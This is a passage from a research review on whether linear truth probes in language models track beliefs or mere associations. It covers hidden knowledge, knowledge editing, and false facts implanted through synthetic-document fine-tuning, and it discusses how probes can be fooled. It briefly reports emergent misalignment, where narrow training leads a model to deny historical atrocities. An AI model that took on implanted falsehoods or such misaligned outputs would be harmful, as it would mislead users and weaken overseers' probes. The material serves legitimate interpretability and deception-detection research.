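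These results are evidence against the idea that truth probes measure only association. The datasets contain nearly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so a probe that ignored "not" could not have done well on both. But the third class is for statements the model lacks knowledge about, and a model has plenty of information about France. The paper's example of a false statement, which places the city of Dharān in Ecuador, is no more tempting than the one about Turing's power loom. The three-way probe could therefore still fail on false statements with strong associations.

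Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same probe to study how familiarity affects truth readings. They trained it to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with one of three other groups relabelled as true: statements about invented things, statements from well-known fiction (such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean) or, as a control, random activations. They then counted how many genuinely true statements the probe no longer classified as true. The table gives these losses as a share of all true test statements, over 16 models.

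| Topic | Invented things | Well-known fiction | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Medical uses of drugs | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

For word definitions, the probes rejected 47% of the true statements they had previously accepted (3,233 of 6,915). For cities, relabelling invented statements did little more damage than relabelling random activations. Dies and colleagues found that statements about invented things lie close to factual ones in activation space, while fiction lies further away. The boundary of "true" is therefore fragile around content that is unfamiliar to the model but resembles fact.

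This experiment changed only the probe's labels, not the model. In a second experiment, Dies and colleagues put 100 of the relabelled statements in the prompt and asked the model to judge true ones. Statements about invented things again caused the most reversals, between 21.4% and 36.3% depending on the topic. Familiarity thus affects both the probes and the models' answers. Both experiments tested only true statements, so they don't show whether a strong association would lead a probe to accept a false one.

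### Where the truth signal comes from

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* that a probe's output on a model's answer can depend on two sources of information, the question and the answer itself. Their probes read activations at the key words of the answer, such as "Columbia" in an answer about the capital of South Carolina. The researchers then blocked attention to the key words of the question. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's output and answer-anchored if it didn't. In answer-anchored cases, the output stayed much the same even when they deleted the question.

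Across 12 models, question-anchored cases tended to involve popular subjects and correct answers, while answer-anchored cases involved obscure subjects and more errors. This matches Cheang and colleagues' finding that information flows strongly from a well-known name to the answer. An association between France and Lyon could affect the probe's verdict through this flow, but it should have little effect in answer-anchored cases, where the probe hardly uses the question.

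A second probe could classify cases by kind, so Luo and colleagues trained a specialist probe for each kind and weighted their outputs by the second probe's estimate. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, this raised the AUROC for detecting hallucinations from 0.89 to 0.92. Adjusting the attention between question and answer raised it to 0.94. The researchers did not report separate results for associated hallucinations, which are the hardest to detect.

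In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed supporting and contradicting sentences before a statement and found that these generally changed the readings of the truth probes they tested. When they moved the activation of a premise along the truth direction, the reading for the conclusion moved too. This is some of the best evidence that truth directions carry more than stored associations, because the model seems to use them to work out what follows from the text. But context that should have made no difference often changed the readings too. A mention of silk and the Rhône might therefore raise the probe's score for Lyon even if the model still answered "Paris".

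### How strong a false association has to be

In the two-component example from the beginning, an inert association makes a probe accept a false statement only if the association is strong enough. The first component is the truth signal that the model uses, and the second measures association. Typical true statements have the activation (1, 1) and typical false ones (−1, −1). A false statement with an association of strength A has the activation (−1, A), and a probe with weights (u, v) gives it the score vA − u. The probe labels it true only if A is greater than u/v.

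| Probe weights (u, v) | Strength A needed to mislead the probe |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | no strength is enough |
| (2, 1) | above 2 |
| (2, 2) | above 1 |
| (1, 2) | above 0.5 |

With equal weights, the false association can mislead the probe only if it is stronger than the association in a typical true statement. The negation test gives a rough idea of the weights. A true negated statement such as "The capital of France is not Nairobi" is at (1, −1), because France and Nairobi are only weakly associated. Its score is u − v, so a linear probe gets such statements systematically wrong only if v is larger than u. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were not linear, but their below-chance accuracy on negated facts suggests that they relied heavily on association and that a moderately strong false association could mislead them.

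An association strong enough to mislead a better probe would usually also determine the model's answer, in which case it would not be inert. The associations that Cheang and colleagues studied influenced the output by definition, and the planted surnames in the other study evidently shaped the models' answers. A strong association can be inert only if something else in the model overrides it, as happened with the false memories in hybrid models.

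Applying these results to inert associations is therefore an inference, and the error rates probably don't carry over. When a model outputs that Obama was born in Chicago, it may have no stronger internal signal for the right answer. A model that correctly answers that the capital of France is Paris does have a stronger signal for Paris than for Lyon, and a truth probe that detects this signal should give "Lyon" a lower score. If so, an inert false association should mislead a truth probe less often than the associations behind hallucinations do.

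## When a model encodes the right answer and gives the wrong one

The reverse of an inert false association occurs when a model gives a wrong answer even though a probe can decode the right one from its activations. Using the attribute lens, researchers found such truths in GPT-J when it repeated falsehoods from its prompt. Researchers often say that the model "knows" the right answer in such cases. If they are right, a model might equally believe a falsehood that it never outputs, so the evidence for hidden knowledge is relevant to the Lyon case by analogy.

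### Why probes and answers disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compares two ways of getting an answer from a model. Querying compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Probing applies a linear probe, trained on question–answer pairs labelled correct or incorrect, to an activation in the model's final layer. In their example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer favours "yes", while the probe favours "no". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of two-choice questions.

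| Questions | GPT2-XL, query | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, query | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes–no questions) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- Confabulation: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
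- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.
- "Deception": the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They take the word from earlier work and do not mean that the model intends to deceive.

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds, and "deception" was common only on CREAK. The probes did better largely because they were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six comparisons, so the model's answers contained information that the probe missed.

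The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples and the model was not. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. On CREAK, both models' original answers were close to guessing, and the researchers suspect that a better prompt would change the results. They did not intervene on the activations, so the study doesn't show that either model could have used the information the probe read.

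### Measuring hidden knowledge

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 of a model's answers to each question and used a probe to pick the one it rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including some where the model usually gave a wrong answer. The method can only succeed if one of the 30 answers is right, so the models did sometimes produce the right answer to these questions. The probes transferred poorly to tasks that needed a different skill, where they rarely beat a simple measure based on output probabilities. This suggests that they were not detecting a general truth signal.

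Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give hidden knowledge a formal definition. Take a question with a set A of correct answers and a set W of plausible wrong ones, and let S be any method of scoring an answer with information from the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to S, is

K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (|A| × |W|)

The full definition averages K over all phrasings of a question, though the experiments used only one phrasing per question. A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities and internal if it can use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

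One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's scores for six answers, of which the first two are correct.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
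| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs, and only the probe ranks all eight correctly. This doesn't require any information about buses, since a probe that favoured answers repeating a word from the question would also put both Volvo answers first. The study's evidence therefore comes from its averages rather than single cases.

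Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. Average K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method, and the gain ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model gave it a probability below 1% and never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

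The researchers tried three of the many possible external methods. Asking the model whether a proposed answer was true always worked best, so a different question can draw out some knowledge that is missing from the model's first answer. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. People can therefore use the information the probe reads, but this selection happens outside the model, and the researchers did not intervene on the activations.

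The averages also hide the cases most relevant to inert false associations. Suppose the probe ranks every answer correctly on 50 of 100 questions and the best external method does so on 40. That difference of 10 could arise if only the probe succeeds on 15 questions and only the external method succeeds on 5. On those 5, the model's outputs favour the truth while the probe favours a falsehood, as in the Lyon case.

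### Three tasks in which the right answer stays inside

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the prompt assigns a value such as "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and then asks for the first key's value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 20% of trials. On trials where it named a wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. With 512 tokens, the probe's success rate fell to 39%. In a variant that gives one key several values in turn and asks for the first, the probe's success rate was 35% with 256 tokens and 12% with 512.

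With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. But restating the value gives the model a fresh copy, so the improvement does not show that the model can use the copy the probe found. Karim and colleagues also copied activations from successful runs into failing ones, and found that late attention layers restored the right value while late MLPs counteracted this. This helps locate the failure, but the right value again came from outside the failing run.

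In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models yes–no questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear probe recovered the answer the prompt supported on at least 96.9% of the 80 questions. The models themselves answered only 35% to 52.5% correctly, because they often followed common sense instead.

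The interventions gave mixed results. On 30 pairs of ordinary questions that differed only in which event was the cause, removing one direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B eliminated 96% of the difference between its output probabilities for the two versions. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the model does use the first direction. Yet shifting activations along it did not reliably correct the wrong answers. Replacing the whole activation near the end of the network with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but the replacement may have worked only because it already encoded a "yes" or "no".

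The clearest sign that the model can use the information came from a change of format. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 99% when it had to choose between options A and B, each naming one direction of cause and effect. The body of the prompt was the same, so the model could evidently work out the right answer from it. This doesn't prove that the model relied on the direction the probe read, and a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on other wordings.

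The third task is counting. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list containing "apple" ten times. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14, although linear probes could read the right count from every layer after the first. The wrong number came from an MLP between 85% and 93% of the way through the network. The right count remains decodable after this MLP, so the MLP seems to add a stronger signal for the wrong number rather than erase the right one, although Venkatesh describes it as overwriting the count.

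Switching off the MLP never corrected a wrong count in the 1B model. In the 3B model, replacing the MLP's output with an average from other lists produced the right answer for 11 words, but the model answered 11 for 10 words and 13 for 12. Separating the words with commas or line breaks made the 3B model count ten words correctly but did not help the 1B model. These results are some evidence that the 3B model can use the count, but they provide none that the 1B model can.

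The probe may have succeeded simply by reading the length of the prompt, because each extra "apple" in its training prompts added one token and changed nothing else. A list of nine apples and one banana distinguishes length from count, and all five models got that list wrong when there were spaces between the words.

### Trying to correct errors from the inside

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen2.5-7B descriptions of 400 patients, of whom 144 needed urgent attention. The model flagged 65 of the 144 (45%), while linear probes separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. Of the interventions they compared, the best added a direction that pointed from missed cases towards detected ones. It corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had flagged. Activation patching corrected 6 and made the model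 miss another 6, and changing features from a sparse autoencoder had no effect.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the cases came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source would label 92% of urgent cases and 27% of harmless ones as urgent, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did better than that, but part of its score may reflect writing style.

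Probes that detect a model's reasoning errors have a similar record. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), replacing activations from a wrong solution with those from a correct one lowered accuracy, and steering away from the error direction helped only modestly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that removing a corrupted value cut the rate at which an error probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise proportionally.

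*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), a study of models that process images, had more success. It reports that steering InternVL2-1B along a probe's direction improved its counting by 6 to 8 points on two of four sets of synthetic images, though stronger steering made its counting worse. This intervention showed that the model could use the direction the probe read, so truths that a probe can decode can sometimes affect a model's output.

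### Applying the same rule to truths and falsehoods

Suppose a model knows a truth whenever a suitable probe decodes it, even if the model never uses it. Knowledge is normally taken to require belief, so a decodable signal would then be enough for belief. It would be enough for false beliefs too, because whether a belief is true depends on the world, not on the model. If the same probe decodes "The capital of France is Lyon" as true, the model would have to believe that Lyon is the capital, even if it always answers "Paris".

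The argument applies to a falsehood only if it passes the same test as the hidden truths, for instance if a correctness probe ranks "Lyon" above "Paris" as an answer. Someone could accept that models have hidden knowledge and still reject an attribute probe's reading.

Such falsehoods probably exist. On CREAK, Liu and colleagues found many cases of "deception" but also many probe errors. If the "deception" cases show that models know the truth and output a falsehood, then the cases in which the model was right and the probe confidently wrong show that models believe a falsehood and output the truth. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the evidence for "deception" is no better.

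In Ding and Zhang's smoking example, the probe reads "smoking prevents lung cancer" from the model's activations, which is true in the prompt's fictional world and false in the real one. The model has unspoken knowledge if the researcher judges it by the prompt, but an unspoken false association and a true answer if the researcher judges it by the real world. The activation is the same under both standards, so whether the model has a belief at all can't depend on which one the researcher chooses.

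### Knowledge as a capacity

One reply is that people know many things they can't immediately recall, and that a model likewise knows what the right prompt can bring out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines such a capacity by behaviour alone. A model encodes a fact if at least one of two prompts built from the fact's original Wikipedia context elicits the right answer more than half the time. It knows the fact if it meets the same threshold on each of four questions, which ask about the fact in both directions with two phrasings each. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Across the 13 models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not directly know.

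An inert falsehood fails both tests if the prompts over which it is inert include contexts of this kind. A truth that no prompt elicits would also fail both. A latent falsehood could pass the test for encoding but fail the test for knowledge, because a passage about silk and the Rhône might elicit "Lyon". The capacity view therefore separates what prompts can elicit from what they can't, whether or not it is true.

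A prompt can also supply the answer rather than help the model retrieve it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's answer with the first token of the correct one. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. But someone told that the name of the 1900 Olympics host city starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it. As a control, the researchers tested each question with the correct first token and again with an incorrect one of the same type and similar probability, such as "L" for London.

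In Llama-3.1 8B, the correct start changed the answer to 74% of the questions and the incorrect start to 78%. The fact that a cue changes an answer is therefore not evidence of knowledge. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, modestly above the 50% expected by chance. This difference may not hold for Lyon, because Sok and colleagues took the incorrect starts from other questions and did not choose falsehoods that the model already associated with the subject.

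A stricter version of the reply would allow only help that favours no particular answer, such as a clearer format or more time to reason. By that standard, success with the A-or-B format shows that Qwen2.5-7B had the capacity to answer the causal questions, and success with commas shows that Llama-3.2-3B could count ten apples. Success after restating the value in the variable-tracking task doesn't show capacity, because the restatement supplies the answer. Even reasoning is not perfectly neutral. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning lets models reach answers they otherwise couldn't, partly by recalling related facts, but that recalling false facts makes the final answer less accurate.

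This version plausibly explains hidden knowledge, and it does not count Lyon as a belief as long as the model keeps answering "Paris" when given such help. It would still count a falsehood as a belief if the same help consistently brought it out. But its evidence is what the model does under various conditions, so accepting it means giving up the claim that a probe's reading is enough to establish a belief.

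### Accuracy as evidence of function

Another reply is that the model probably has a mechanism that tracks truth, since a probe that is right about thousands of facts missing from its training data is unlikely to be right by luck. Training could have produced this mechanism because it improved prediction, as in the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues. An isolated falsehood has no such record of success, so perhaps only the truths should count as representations.

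The probe's record covers all its readings, including the one on Lyon. If its accuracy elsewhere shows that it reads a mechanism that tracks the truth, then a false reading looks like an error by that mechanism, and therefore like a false belief. In that case, the argument from function supports the symmetry it was meant to break.

High overall accuracy can also be weak evidence that a probe is right when it disagrees with the model. When they disagree on a two-choice question, exactly one of them is right. On BoolQ, GPT-J's probe was 0.7 points more accurate than its answers. If the two disagreed on 20% of the questions, then only the probe was right on 10.35% of the questions and only the model on 9.65%, so the probe was right in just 52% of the disagreements. On CREAK the difference was 20.6 points. If they disagreed on 40% of the questions, the probe was right in 76% of the disagreements.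 That would be better evidence that the model encodes right answers it doesn't give, but the probe would still be wrong in about a quarter of the disagreements.

The reply still holds if the false reading has a different cause from the true ones. In the two-component example, the misreading comes entirely from the unused trace of association. To show this for Lyon, a researcher would have to intervene on that reading. A reading that favours a right answer the model didn't give needs the same check, since a strong association can also lead a probe to the right answer.

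## What false facts implanted on purpose show

Researchers who implant a false fact in a model know which falsehood they added and can compare the changed model with the original. With false associations picked up in training, nobody can list them all, and nobody has an otherwise identical model without them.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They tested whether models used the fact in related tasks and kept to it when challenged, and whether their activations for it resembled those for true statements.

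### Three ways to implant a fact

Prompting presents the false fact as true in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one.

Direct editing changes a small part of the model. The method they tested, AlphaEdit, looks for a layer that holds the original fact and changes one weight matrix W in that layer's MLP. If k is the activation for the subject and v is the output that leads to the new attribute, the change Δ has to satisfy

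(W + Δ)k = v

To protect the model's other knowledge, AlphaEdit also requires Δk′ ≈ 0 for activations k′ from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

Synthetic document fine-tuning implants a false fact through ordinary training. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that take the fact for granted, and researchers train the target model on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each fact. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

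They implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The table sorts the facts by plausibility. The cutoff is the date the model's training data ends.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
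| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against the Assad regime in December 2024 failed |

Each fact came with several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, including reasons and consequences.

### Use in related tasks

One of the egregious false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). To see whether a model used it, the researchers asked the model for smart oven code or for advice on safety in commercial kitchens. In the main example Slocum and colleagues use, the model had to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses.

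Prompted and document-trained models both used the implanted facts in these tests, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. Edited models mostly did not use them. High scores for events after the training cutoff are weak evidence that the implanting worked. The original model often favoured the false version too, because the real events were surprising and were not in its training data.

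With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, models trained on paraphrases of a single description gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on varied documents, but they used the false fact much less in the related tasks. A model can therefore learn to state a falsehood while hardly using it elsewhere.

### What edited weights leave behind

AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, and more edits per fact did not consistently help. This is partly because the method suits facts with a short subject and attribute, such as changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome. It uses the activation at the subject's last token, which in a longer claim also contains information about the preceding words.

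Edits to simple facts do change direct answers. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven editing methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After an edit replaced Joe Biden with Donald Trump, for example, a model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before that prompt, the model went back to Biden. The table shows how often four of the methods succeeded on direct prompts, and how often the original answer returned after three kinds of added text.

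| Method | Success on direct prompts | Original returns after its Wikipedia summary | After repetition of its name | After a question that names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| PMET | 95–100% | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| ROME | 100% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 53% | 40% | 37% |

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which reversion had occurred, so these rates do not measure how often edits fail in general. All the added texts also contain the original answer, so the model may partly be repeating a word from the prompt.

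Repetition probably doesn't fully explain the reversion. Xie and colleagues found that particular attention heads in the later layers write the original answer to the last position, and interventions showed that these heads contribute to the reversion. At the subject's own token, the new answer still ranked above the original in the early layers, even when the added text was present. The original fact therefore behaves like a latent association. This is the reverse of the Lyon case, because the original is usually true and the edit false.

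An implanted false fact is at most a partly inert association when the edited model states it but plans and estimates as the original model would. The fact then affects the model's answers to direct questions but not its planning or estimating. Even this reading combines two experiments. Xie and colleagues showed that direct answers changed for simple facts, while Slocum and colleagues showed that complex facts failed to affect related tasks. Neither group established that a probe could decode the new fact during the tasks in which it had no effect.

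### Scrutiny and debate

Slocum and colleagues next told each model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and to answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained models' answers changed only slightly, while prompted models often stopped giving the implanted fact. In the Kansas example, the document-trained model again answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and edited models correctly answered that it had failed.

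The facts implanted by document training also mostly survived a four-turn debate with a model that argued against them. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B was tested on six facts with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, it changed sides partway through at most 10% of the time.

Egregious facts were less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. Detailed search results that contradicted an implanted fact also made the model adhere to it much less. But false search results swayed the original model about as strongly, so the effect of the search results is only weak evidence that the implanted belief was shallow.

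Another result bears on the objection that such behaviour may be role-play. When the training conversations labelled the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true, it did not keep to them once the researchers removed that instruction.

### Standard truth probes

For the standard test, Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on 200 true and false statements about the categories of real things, such as whether a name belongs to a company or a plant. They then turned multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact into pairs of statements, one ending with the true option and one with the false. They counted an implant as successful on a pair only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true statement false.

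By this measure, both prompting and document training fooled the probe on most facts, but not on the most egregious falsehoods. The researchers do not list direct editing among the methods that did so. If partly inert associations easily misled truth probes, edited facts would probably have misled this one. But the edits may have implanted too little of each fact for the probe to detect.

"Fooled" here means that the probe labelled a false fact as true. A document-trained model used the false fact in its work and defended it, so that label matches the model's behaviour and is correct if the goal is to measure belief.

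Facts implanted by prompting are a harder case, because the model gave them up when told to scrutinise its beliefs. The researchers therefore applied the probe again with that instruction in place. Its readings fell more for prompted facts than for document-trained ones, and the models' answers had shown the same pattern. The probe was apparently tracking something that changed with the context rather than an inert association, which would have stayed the same.

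The test format may explain part of this. In a multiple-choice question, the probe reads the activation at the letter of the chosen option. By then the model may have worked out which letter it would choose itself, and the probe could be detecting whether that letter matches the chosen one. If so, it would not detect an inert association, which by definition does not affect the model's choice. With full written answers, the probe often scored the false version higher even in the original model, which makes those results harder to interpret.

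### Probes trained on implanted facts

A stricter test is to look for any direction that separates the implanted falsehoods from true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single 8-billion-parameter model and also used 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a linear probe on statements about 59 of the 60 topics, labeled by whether they were true in the real world, and tested it on the remaining topic. They call this an adversarial probe because it is trained to classify the implanted falsehoods as false.

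The adversarial probes detected most of the false facts. But when the facts were implanted by training on documents, the probes missed all those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The misses on later events are unsurprising, since the model had never learned what really happened. The other three misses are more informative because the original training data contradicted those facts.

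Standard and adversarial probes can give opposite readings of the same implanted fact. If a model believed everything that a probe could decode from it, it would both believe and disbelieve that fact. Choosing between the readings requires some other criterion, such as which direction the model uses. The researchers did not run interventions to test this.

An adversarial probe may also detect something other than falsity. Using a sparse autoencoder, Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe aligned with features for false geography and conspiracy theories, as a truth probe should, but also with features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe could have identified the implanted facts by the tone of their training data.

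The implanted true facts were meant to keep the probe from using synthetic origin as a clue to whether a fact was true. When they were left out of its training data, the probe detected more of the earlier events as false, although two still mostly passed as true. Training on documents evidently leaves a trace that a probe can detect and that is unrelated to the fact's truth. Slocum and colleagues therefore caution that a model may represent an implanted fact differently without disbelieving it.

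### Traces in unrelated text

Training on the synthetic documents without the added web pages also changed how models processed text on other subjects. The average difference between the trained and original models' activations on ordinary web text encoded the topic of the implanted fact. Adding more of this difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling the synthetic documents.

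The trace seems to reflect the implanted fact's prominence rather than its truth. Some models named the fact when they were told that they had recently been trained on something false and asked to guess what it was. They named it about as often when told that the information was true. A probe for the topic would detect it in many runs where it is irrelevant, much as an attribute probe might detect Lyon at every mention of France. Detecting the topic would not show that the model held any belief about it.

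Another researcher repeated the document training on Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three false facts: the cake recipe, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. A mass-mean probe gave each statement a probability of being true. The table shows how this probability changed for the implanted fact and for 20 related statements that the fact should make more likely.

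| Implanted fact | Model | Probability before | Change | Average change in related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the 3B model, implanting the false facts affected related statements, but it also affected unrelated control statements. In the 8B model, the controls stayed mostly stable, but for two of the three facts the related statements did not become more likely. A rise in one statement's score is therefore not good evidence that the model's broader beliefs about the subject have changed. The dwarf planet claim is another reason for caution, because the probe scored it as very probably true before it was implanted.

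Training on false facts also made the probe separate simple truths from falsehoods less clearly. In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average probabilities for the two fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The researcher attributes this to the false content, but training on mathematical reasoning also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so a change of subject matter may be enough to cause it.

### Historical characters

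In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) implanted whole outlooks instead of single facts. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. For comparison, they wrote 120 falsehoods that were on similar topics but that the character would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

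The researchers compared several ways of producing a character. The simpler methods were a system prompt, a list of biographical facts, and fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, first trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on many other subjects.

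The researchers rescaled the truth probe's score so that it averaged 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. To test the model's behaviour, they had it assert a falsehood and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked it questions whose answers depended on the falsehood.

| Training | Change in probe score | Model defends the falsehood | Model reasons from the falsehood |
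|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on in-character answers identified itself as the character 98% of the time, yet its probe scores hardly changed. In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model, speaking as Darwin, asserted that the aether exists. When challenged, it replied, still as Darwin, that he was not a physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

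The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The emergent misalignment statements were about different subjects. The +0.28 in that row applies only to claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the behavioural figures cover 390 statements on 13 topics, some of them neutral.

Probe scores were also somewhat related to behaviour on individual statements. Models trained on in-character answers defended a falsehood about 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below the mean, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so a single probe score is a weak predictor of whether the model will defend a claim. For some kinds of misaligned claim, the behaviour changed a lot but the probe score barely changed.

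Fine-tuning can also change the direction a probe needs to read. After emergent misalignment training, the best truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original one (1 would mean no change), so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. After Open Character Training, the new probes gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected. The original probe did not, although the model had begun to deny such truths more often.

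Playing a character had little effect on the truth probe, even though Slocum and colleagues found that prompting made truth probes classify false statements as true. One likely reason is that their prompts argued for a fact as convincingly as possible, whereas the character prompts described a person and a period. A model can produce what Darwin would have said without treating it as true, and the truth probe appears to detect the difference.

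### From implanted facts to inert ones

When researchers implant a false fact by training a model on documents that state it, they know the training data is false, but only later tests can show whether the model believes the fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that these tests require much the same methods as checking any other belief.

The implanted falsehoods that most clearly fooled standard probes also affected the models' output, so they were not inert. In this respect the results favour truth probes, because their readings tended to rise when a model defended a falsehood and reasoned from it. The results include no case where a truth probe labelled a falsehood true but the falsehood had no effect on the output.

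Inert associations probably also form differently from implanted facts. The link between France and Lyon can form from accurate text, whereas an implanted fact comes from thousands of documents that assert it and describe its consequences. A truth probe might respond to a claim repeated 40,000 times in training but not to a link between two names.

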